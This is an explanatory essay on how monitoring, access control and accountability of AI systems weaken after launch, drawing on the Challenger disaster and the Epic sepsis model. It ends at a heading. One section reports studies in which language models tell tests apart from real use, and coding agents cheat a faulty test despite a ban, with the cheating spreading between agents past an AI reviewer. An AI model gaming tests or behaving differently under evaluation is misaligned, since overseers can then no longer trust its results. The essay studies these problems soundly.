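# Why AI oversight fails after launch: how monitoring, access control and accountability weaken once a model is in live use

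## What changes when a pilot becomes a live service

Oversight of an AI system is everything people do to learn how the system behaves and to correct or stop it. Organisations tend to do a lot of it before launch. They run a pilot, which is a closely watched trial with few users and an end date, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. If they do, the system enters production, or live use, when real work or real users depend on it. In several well-documented failures, from the space shuttle to the coding assistants of 2026, checking weakened after that point, when more people relied on the system.

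In a hypothetical example, a benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer claims. For six weeks the assistant drafts replies to 300 claims, and four caseworkers decide each claim themselves before they look at the draft. The caseworkers find no errors. The office then opens the assistant to the whole country, where it answers 50,000 claims and queries a day.

Oversight of that assistant has three parts. Monitoring means measuring its behaviour in live use, for instance by having staff re-decide a sample of claims each week. Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may view, change or run something, such as which files the assistant can open and which engineers can rewrite its instructions. Accountability means that a named person or body must answer for the assistant and has the power to change or stop it. Some writers use "oversight" more narrowly. In *How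 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses it to mean the ability to track what AI systems do in use and to understand what happened after an incident. That definition covers learning of a fault, but oversight in the wider sense also requires that an office can get someone to fix it.

### What launch changes

The obvious change is volume, which affects the checkers as much as the assistant. Four caseworkers can read 300 drafts. At two minutes each, 50,000 drafts take 1,667 hours to read, a day's work for about 208 people, and an office that bought an assistant to save labour will not hire them. Staff will instead read a sample, or only the drafts that a filter flags, so most answers will reach claimants without a caseworker having read them.

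Pilots also tend to rely on willing participants. The office picks a branch whose manager likes the idea, and the branch sends its simpler claims, from people with one job and one address. The live service also has to handle claims from a daughter writing for her father, a seasonal worker with five employers, and a fraudster who rewords a claim until it gets through. The fraudster had little reason to try this during the pilot, because a caseworker still decided every claim.

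Even if the pilot's claimants had matched the public perfectly, the match would not last. Benefit rates go up in April, or a large factory closes and thousands of people with redundancy payments apply in the same month. Engineers call this drift, meaning that the model's data or conditions have changed and earlier test results no longer describe how it performs. The assistant may also change, because the supplier replaces the underlying model or an engineer edits its instructions, and the pilot's results then no longer apply to the system in use.

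In the pilot, the assistant only wrote drafts in a document. In production it has to save time, so it gets a login, first to read the claimant's file, later to update it, and perhaps eventually to suspend a payment. With each new permission, a mistake in what the assistant writes can more easily lead to a wrong action. Each connected system can also fail or change independently. Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access needed for its task. The office will find this easy to follow in the pilot but harder afterwards, because every request for wider access will come with a good reason.

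Less visibly, the office loses its ground truth, the correct answer against which staff can score an output. The pilot had it because caseworkers decided every claim by hand. In production, nobody decides claims a second time, because the assistant was meant to save that work. The office learns of errors through appeals, which arrive months late and only from people who suspected a mistake and had the energy to contest it. If a claimant receives a plausible but wrong refusal and gives up, the error never appears in the office's figures. This is a silent failure, one that triggers no alarm because nothing measures it or because the output looks normal.

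Staff attention fades for ordinary reasons. During the pilot, the caseworkers knew that somebody wanted their opinion of the assistant. A year later, they have a queue and a target, and they have seen many drafts that were fine. They are under operational pressure, the daily demand for speed, volume, low cost or uninterrupted service that competes with checking. A pilot involves little of this pressure because the old process still handles the real workload.

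When a pilot becomes a live service, the project team moves on to other work, including the people who knew why the assistant should never answer questions about disability payments. The IT department now runs the servers, the benefits department owns the policy and the supplier owns the model, so each can say with some truth that a wrong answer is somebody else's responsibility. If a caseworker spots a fault, the remedy may be a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version, but somebody must have the authority to order one and be willing to explain the interruption.

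Little of this is controversial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, also says that controlled tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use. People disagree more about how much a good pilot proves, a question that can be partly answered with numbers.

### The arithmetic of a clean trial

This problem arose in medicine long before it arose in AI. The paper *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital short of heart-monitoring beds that moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has come to harm. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are not enough to prove that it is zero, so the hospital still needs to estimate how high it could be.

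Suppose each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* cases in a trial succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. That bound is about 3% for the hospital and 1% for the benefits office, which had 300 claims without a failure. A 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. At 99% confidence, the benefits office's bound rises to about 1.5%.

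The same formula gives the chance that a pilot will reveal a particular fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, a pilot of 500 cases has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, chance of revealing it. At 50,000 uses a day, the same fault appears about 50 times a day. To have a 95% chance of finding it before launch, the office would need a pilot of roughly 3,000 cases.

Monitoring can catch a fault that a pilot missed because the checks add up over time. If staff check a random 1% of live answers, or 500 a day, they have the same 39% chance of finding the fault on any one day as the 500-case pilot had. Over seven days they check 3,500 answers, and the chance rises to 97%. About 350 claimants will have had a wrong answer by then, but that is far fewer than if the fault ran for a year. The calculation assumes that staff do check 500 answers every day and recognise a wrong one when they see it.

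The 1% ceiling means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would occur less than one time in twenty, not that 1% of answers will fail. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in further predictions or decisions can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a view of which rates were plausible before the trial and updates it with the results. Their warning extends to supposedly neutral starting points, which can give conflicting results. If the office starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 300 clean cases leave an expected 331 failures in 100,000 uses. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice that puts more weight near 0 and near 100%, gives 166. Winkler and his co-authors would have the office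 start from what it knows, such as the error rates of similar assistants elsewhere.

Drug-safety specialists also use the rule to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The bound can also understate the risk when its three assumptions fail, and pilots routinely break them.

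The cases must be independent. If the 300 claims are 30 distinct situations, each in ten near-identical versions, the assistant will tend to get all ten versions of a situation right or all ten wrong. The office then has closer to 30 cases than 300, and the ceiling rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

The trial must also have the same mix of cases as live use. Suppose 2% of the public have income from two countries. Even a representative pilot of 300 would contain only about six of them, and six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 39% in that group. A pilot at a branch where nobody has foreign income would provide no information about them. The office could accurately report a flawless trial and then fail a large share of one kind of claimant in live use.

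A trial with no recorded failures limits only the rate of failures that the checkers would have caught. If they catch half of all failures, 300 clean cases put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 2%; if they catch one in ten, the limit is 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that when a trial is claimed to have found no harm, reviewers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. An AI pilot can easily fall short on detection, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Duration also matters because a six-week pilot in autumn cannot include the April change in benefit rates, however many claims it covers.

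A larger pilot gives more precise estimates but does little to test the assumption that live use will resemble the pilot. If all three thousand claims in a pilot are tidy and come from one friendly branch, the results may not hold for messier claims or other branches.

### Two limits particular to current AI

Making tests match real use is harder when the system under test can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with two co-authors from AISI, tested whether 12 language models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. On a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

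Models showed this ability when asked to, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether they act on it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post that relays these figures, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices moved or how far. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions in production, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for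 had a substantial effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen did not find the familiar problem of a model that behaves well when tested and badly afterwards. Their result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a pilot, because a test score can be too low as well as too high, and the office has to measure live behaviour to find out which.

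The other limit concerns failures that depend on the presence of other AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Many organisations now run these agents in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and forbade them to trick the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Adding an AI reviewer did not contain the cheating. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that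 then saw the offending code still cheated.

A pilot with one agent would have found this fault at a rate of 7% and badly underestimated it. It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. Even without other agents present, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after merely reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An organisation could catch that part of the problem by testing a single agent with the exact instructions it will have in production.

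Both limits shift work from the pilot to monitoring in live use, and AI agents are also becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. It finds that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

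### More failures, or only more use?

A defender of the benefits office might say that none of this shows anything wrong with its oversight. The assistant still fails once in 1,000 cases, but it now handles more cases, so there are more failures, and newspapers report them without giving the failure rate.

This is a good objection, and sometimes it is correct. Fifty wrong answers a day sounds like a collapse in quality and may be exactly the rate that the pilot, had it been large enough, would have found. Anyone who claims that a system got worse after launch owes the reader a rate. But the objection covers only one of the things that can go wrong, and it helps to write them all down:

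failures that reach people = uses × failure rate × share that nobody catches.

Each factor corresponds to a different claim about why live systems cause harm. The claim of more exposure is that the number of uses rises, so rare faults have many more chances to occur even though the system and the checking are as good as before. The claim of different conditions is that the failure rate changes because the users, the data, the connected systems or the model have changed. The claim of weaker oversight concerns the last factor, and holds that people catch a smaller share of failures, catch them later, or catch them but cannot get anything done about them.

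In an invented example, the assistant handles 50,000 cases a day in its first month of live use and fails in 0.1% of them. Staff catch 45 of the 50 daily failures and miss five. Six months later the volume is the same, but the benefit rules have changed and the failure rate has risen to 0.4%, or 200 a day. Staff are busier and catch only 20, so 180 wrong answers a day get through. With volume unchanged, the change in conditions multiplied the number of uncaught failures by four, and the decline in checking multiplied it by nine.

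The three claims call for different evidence. For exposure, an investigator needs counts of use and a failure rate that held steady. For changed conditions, it helps to compare the cases on which the system failed with those in the pilot, or to run the old tests on the new cases. To show that oversight weakened, an investigator needs to know which checks people dropped, how long a fault ran before anyone saw it, who received a warning and what they did next. This also requires some idea of what the checking was like before, since oversight that was poor from the start has not weakened. All three claims can be true of one system, and they interact, because a rise in volume is often why staff stop reading.

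The office's log can also mislead. It shows 45 errors a day in the first month and 20 a day six months later, so the assistant appears to have improved by more than half. A manager with a budget to meet could reasonably decide to check less, which would reduce the number of logged errors further. This is one way that what sociologists call normalization of deviance can begin: people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed.

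## Challenger, where each safe flight was taken as proof

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA, the US space agency, had flown 24 earlier shuttle missions without losing a crew. Unlike the benefits office, it also had a good record of the fault. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after almost every flight, and engineers took them apart and measured the damage.

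### A seal that should never have met hot gas

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. A pair of rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A test in 1977 gave an early warning, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Thiokol's engineers pressurized a casing with water and expected the joint to squeeze shut, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened the grip on the rings. Thiokol thought this would cause no significant problem. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He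 then wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed. The investigators found no reply to either.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary ring (the one nearer the fire) eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody ever found deeper damage in a joint of that kind. Marshall did not assign the damage a number in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.

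In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so Michael Weeks at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He said people thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but extreme cases.

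### How the limit moved

The tenth mission, in February 1984, damaged rings in both boosters, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Managers concluded that erosion was no reason to delay a launch. The design had allowed for no erosion, but the working limit was now 0.090 inches, about 5% less than the amount missing from the test ring.

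The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, attacked this reasoning about margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He rejected a later claim that the seals had a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. He also pointed out that the erosion formula was a curve drawn through scattered measurements, some of them twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

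Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it. In early 1984 they raised the standard pressure so the putty could not hide a bad seal. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas jetted through them at ignition. Joints between segments had shown damage on one of the first nine flights. After the change, they showed damage on more than half. Engineers on both sides knew this but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint passed its test.

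In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the primary O-ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a secondary O-ring. Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA's Marshall center that cold made such leaks more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Its 18-page briefing was reduced to a one-page chart for the top-level review. The chart left out temperature and justified the risk partly by the secondary O-ring, which NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier. In later bench tests at 100°F, the rubber followed the moving metal without losing contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

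On a flight in April 1985, the primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring held but was also burned. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which is meant to block flights until someone resolves the problem or shows that it will not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, reasoning that a stronger leak test on the nozzle joint had fixed the cause. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the inquiry, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was also suspect. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, but the top two levels of management apparently never heard of this one.

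In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director asked for old problems to be closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol then wrote a memo requesting closure, although his company's task force was still looking for a fix. When the inquiry's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had refused the request. Staff logged the problem as closed anyway, which he called an error, and the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

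### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's planned launch time. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature of any previous launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that rubber stiffened by the cold would seal too slowly, but he could not quantify the concern when asked.

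Mulloy replied, by his later account to the Rogers Commission, that no launch rule covered joint temperature, that NASA had flown 24 times under the existing rules, and that a 53°F minimum might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour. During that time, Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again, and Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launch.

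The contractor normally had to show that the booster was ready, but Lund testified that that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he noticed the switch only days later. Thiokol could not prove this, because the seals had held on every earlier flight. Witnesses disagreed about the pressure from NASA. Hardy thought the discussion was typical of many before it, Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Whatever anyone intended, the launch was allowed to go ahead despite a lack of evidence about cold seals that would have stopped it under the usual rule.

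Mulloy's 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they sounded. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so the record did little to show which group was right.

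### The flights left off the plot

NASA did have evidence about temperature, but the people on the call misread it. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley re-examined the data in a 1989 article, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a university teaching sheet. An important plot in the discussion showed the joint temperature for each of the seven flights that had damaged rings between segments. The points formed a rough U, with damage at both 53°F and 75°F, so the participants concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights with no damage because they believed those flights could add nothing about the effect of temperature.

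The flights without O-ring damage had all been at warmer temperatures. The Rogers Commission pointed out that, when these flights were included, O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

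Dalal and his co-authors fitted a model to the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, against at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13% is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than the coldest flight in the data, and the estimate assumes the trend continues that far. But anyone who plotted all the flights could see that the risk rose as the temperature fell.

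### What a quiet month is worth

A long run without disaster should reassure people to some degree, and the degree can be calculated. Suppose that the benefits office puts the chance of a serious defect in its assistant at 20%. Its monitor never raises a false alarm, and if the defect exists, the monitor has a fixed chance *c* of catching it in any month. After one quiet month, Bayes' rule gives

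chance of a defect = 0.2(1 − *c*) / [0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.8].

If 200 of 1,000 offices have the defect, a monitor that catches 90% of defects raises the alarm in 180 offices. The other 820 have no alarm, but 20 of them have the defect, so the chance of a defect in an office with no alarm is 20/820, or 2.4%. If the monitor catches only 10%, 980 offices have no alarm and 180 of those have the defect, which is 18%. A monitor that cannot detect the defect never raises the alarm, so the chance stays at 20% however long the offices go without one.

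| Share of defects caught each month | Quiet offices after one month, out of 1,000 | Chance of a defect after one quiet month | Chance after twelve quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 | 2.4% | practically zero |
| 10% | 980 | 18% | 6.6% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

The last column assumes that each month gives the monitor an independent chance to catch a problem. If so, an office with the 10% monitor needs 22 quiet months to become as confident as an office with the 90% monitor would be after one.

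Now suppose the office cuts its checking, and the monitor's chance of catching the defect in a given month falls from 90% to 10%. If the defect is there, the first alarm now takes ten months on average instead of 1.1. The manager sees a longer stretch without alarms, but each quiet month is weaker evidence that the defect is absent.

NASA's inspections monitored the seals well and did raise alarms, but managers weakened the monitoring by changing what counted as an alarm. Once they had accepted erosion up to a certain depth, they treated a ring burned to that depth as within experience and needing no new response. The Rogers Commission criticised this practice of following up only anomalies outside the range of earlier flights, because it could let major problems drop out of the reporting system. The safe flights were also weak evidence that the seals would work in the cold, since a warm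 launch has almost no chance of exposing a fault that appears only at low temperatures. Twenty of the 24 earlier flights had joints at 66°F or above, and they would probably have gone just as well if the seals were useless at 31°F.

### Theories of drift

Vaughan went into the archives expecting to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report had led her to picture "amoral, calculating managers". Instead, she found an organisation that followed a clear procedure for making decisions. In her account, the same steps were repeated: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, a formal decision to accept the risk, and a launch. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous one had accepted, so nobody had to approve a large change.

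This explains much that reckless management alone would not, including why engineers also signed the paperwork. But it makes NASA look more orderly than it was. Marshall broke a rule by not reporting the launch constraint to the level above it, and it failed to log the first eroded O-ring.

If the managers were gambling, NASA could address the problem by replacing them. But if an entire working culture had redefined the danger, as Vaughan (2016) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, their successors would probably accept the same risks. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to accept it. The accident board's report described the same process as in 1986, but it is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, as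 *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* records.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why the movement tends to be in one direction. He describes an organisation working within three limits. It goes bankrupt if it produces too little, exhausts its staff if it asks too much of them, and has accidents if it takes too much risk. People feel the first two limits every day and edge away from them, which moves them towards the third. In the original caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), he writes that under strong pressures behaviour "will very likely migrate" that way. A computer simulation described in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the effect. This shows that the idea is internally consistent, but not how many real organisations behave this way.

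In *Friendly Fire*, Snook studied a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedure tells them to do. An auditor with a copy of the procedure could detect this drift. Detecting it would have been harder at NASA, where the written limits had changed along with the practice. An auditor there would have had to compare the current limit with the original design, which allowed no erosion.

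### Does the pattern fit AI laboratories?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most advanced AI are subject to the same forces. It draws four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Competition between laboratories, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release. Prior success gives false assurance when a model passes its tests and is used without incident, and people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, as when a safety team's findings do not reach those who decide on a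 release. Independent oversight erodes when companies write, run and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator.

They go too far on false assurance when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. In the example above, one quiet month with a good monitor lowered the chance of a defect from 20% to 2.4%. The inference fails when the monitor is poor or nobody knows how good it is. To judge whether a laboratory is making this mistake, we would need to know what share of serious faults its monitoring catches.

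The choice of cases is a larger difficulty, because all three ended in disaster. If a hundred organisations relaxed a safety standard in much the same way and three of them had a catastrophe, someone who studied only those three would find drift every time and learn nothing about the other 97. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more plausible that drift is common, but it does not show how likely a drifting organisation is to come to harm.

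They studied the laboratories from outside, relying mainly on published safety policies, public statements by researchers who resigned, and other people's papers. They cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already reversed, but three of these date from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots and agents. The four works can help explain why a reversal might happen, but they can't show what people said at a release meeting in 2026. For Challenger, nearly everyone who mattered on the call gave sworn testimony.

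Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof, and that resignations and rewritten policies would also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They note that AI companies are far more aware of such risks than NASA was, and that an engineer can measure a burned O-ring, while it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a warning at all. To distinguish learning from drift without inside access, they propose classifying each revision of a laboratory's safety policy as stricter or looser and comparing the dates with events. Changes should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, whereas the rules should loosen when a competitor moves if it is drifting.

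Their most practical advice is that a laboratory releasing a model in stages should need positive evidence of safety before each new stage, and that the people with the power to stop a release should not answer to those who want to ship it. Previous launches would count as precedent but would not prove that the next one was safe. Under that rule, Boisjoly's inability to quantify the danger would have been a reason to wait for warmer weather.

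## A hospital sepsis alarm whose accuracy in use went unmeasured

A hospital can't inspect a sepsis alarm for failures the way NASA could take apart a shuttle's boosters after a flight and see how badly the seals had burned. If the alarm doesn't go off and a patient deteriorates, nothing in the record marks the case as a software failure. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted one such alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, before independent researchers had adequately tested it on patients in ordinary care.

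### What the model did

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors still miss many cases.

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes, it added up weighted items from the patient's record and converted the total into a risk score, and staff got an alert if the score reached a level the hospital had chosen. Epic had built it from more than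 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's records software. Because the model came with that software, a hospital could switch it on without running its own pilot.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), the same 0.5-to-1 scale on which Li and colleagues scored language models. Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

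### One alert in eight

In June 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, part of the University of Michigan, published a test of the model on the hospital system's own patients. The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by about 28,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and identified afterwards which ones had involved sepsis. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, since a warning is no use by then. The model's AUC was 0.63.

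The counts make this easier to picture. The alert level was a score of 6.

| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 843 of those 6,971 alerts were right, a positive predictive value of 12%.

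The figure is low partly because the model is weak and partly because sepsis is rare. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, but there were 14 patients without sepsis for every one who had it, so false alarms far outnumbered correct alerts. If half the patients had had sepsis, about two-thirds of the same model's alerts would have been correct. Even if the model had caught every case at Michigan, with the same number of false alarms, fewer than a third of its alerts would have been correct.

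Many of the correct alerts could not have helped either, because doctors had already given most of the 843 patients antibiotics on time. Only 183 were treated late, so a doctor would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

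Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes alone, while the Michigan team combined public health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes supported by clinical signs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, but he considered billing codes too imprecise to matter to a hospital or its patients.

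### Why the wards could not see it

Two teams with complete records could not agree on which patients had sepsis, so staff on a busy ward had little chance of tracking whether the alerts were right. The nurse who saw an alert is caring for other patients by the time the evidence is complete, because cultures take days to grow, organs recover or fail over days, and billing codes come after the patient has gone home.

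False alerts are easier to measure than missed cases. A doctor who reviews 100 alerts and finds 12 correct can be fairly confident that the true share of correct alerts is between about 7% and 20%. At Michigan, about 5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a reviewer would have had to read roughly 920 of those records to find 50 missed cases. A hospital that reviews only its alerts can learn that many are false without discovering that two-thirds of sepsis cases never trigger one.

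Treatment makes accuracy harder still to measure, because it changes the outcome the model is meant to predict. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the alarm flags 60 of them. Doctors respond quickly, and 30 of the 60 recover before they meet the definition of sepsis. These are the patients the alarm helped most, but they are recorded as false alarms. The records then show 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged, so the alarm's sensitivity appears to be 43% when it was really 60%.

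Measured accuracy can also be too high. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, counts a patient as a case if their organs deteriorate around the time a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert is then counted as correct. Patients whose sepsis was never treated do not count as cases, so when both the model and the doctors miss a case, the test does not record it as a miss.

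The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently for a time, hiding its scores from staff, before the hospital relies on its alerts. When Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions of Epic's model at four health systems, they wanted to test both silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. That makes a large distortion less likely, though the rate would also stay level if the cases the alerts prevented were offset by the extra diagnoses they prompted.

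Staff who receive seven false alarms for every true one tend to develop alert fatigue and stop responding, even to the true alarms. The Michigan researchers counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded, so their study does not show how many warnings were ignored. Alert fatigue also weakens monitoring, because a nurse who dismisses an alert without examining the patient gives the hospital no evidence of whether the alert was correct.

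The IT department's monitoring screens would not have helped much, because a model's accuracy can fall while processor and memory use stay normal. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) make this point in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies of ways to keep AI systems accountable in live use. They found more proposed designs and prototypes than tests under realistic conditions.

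### April 2020

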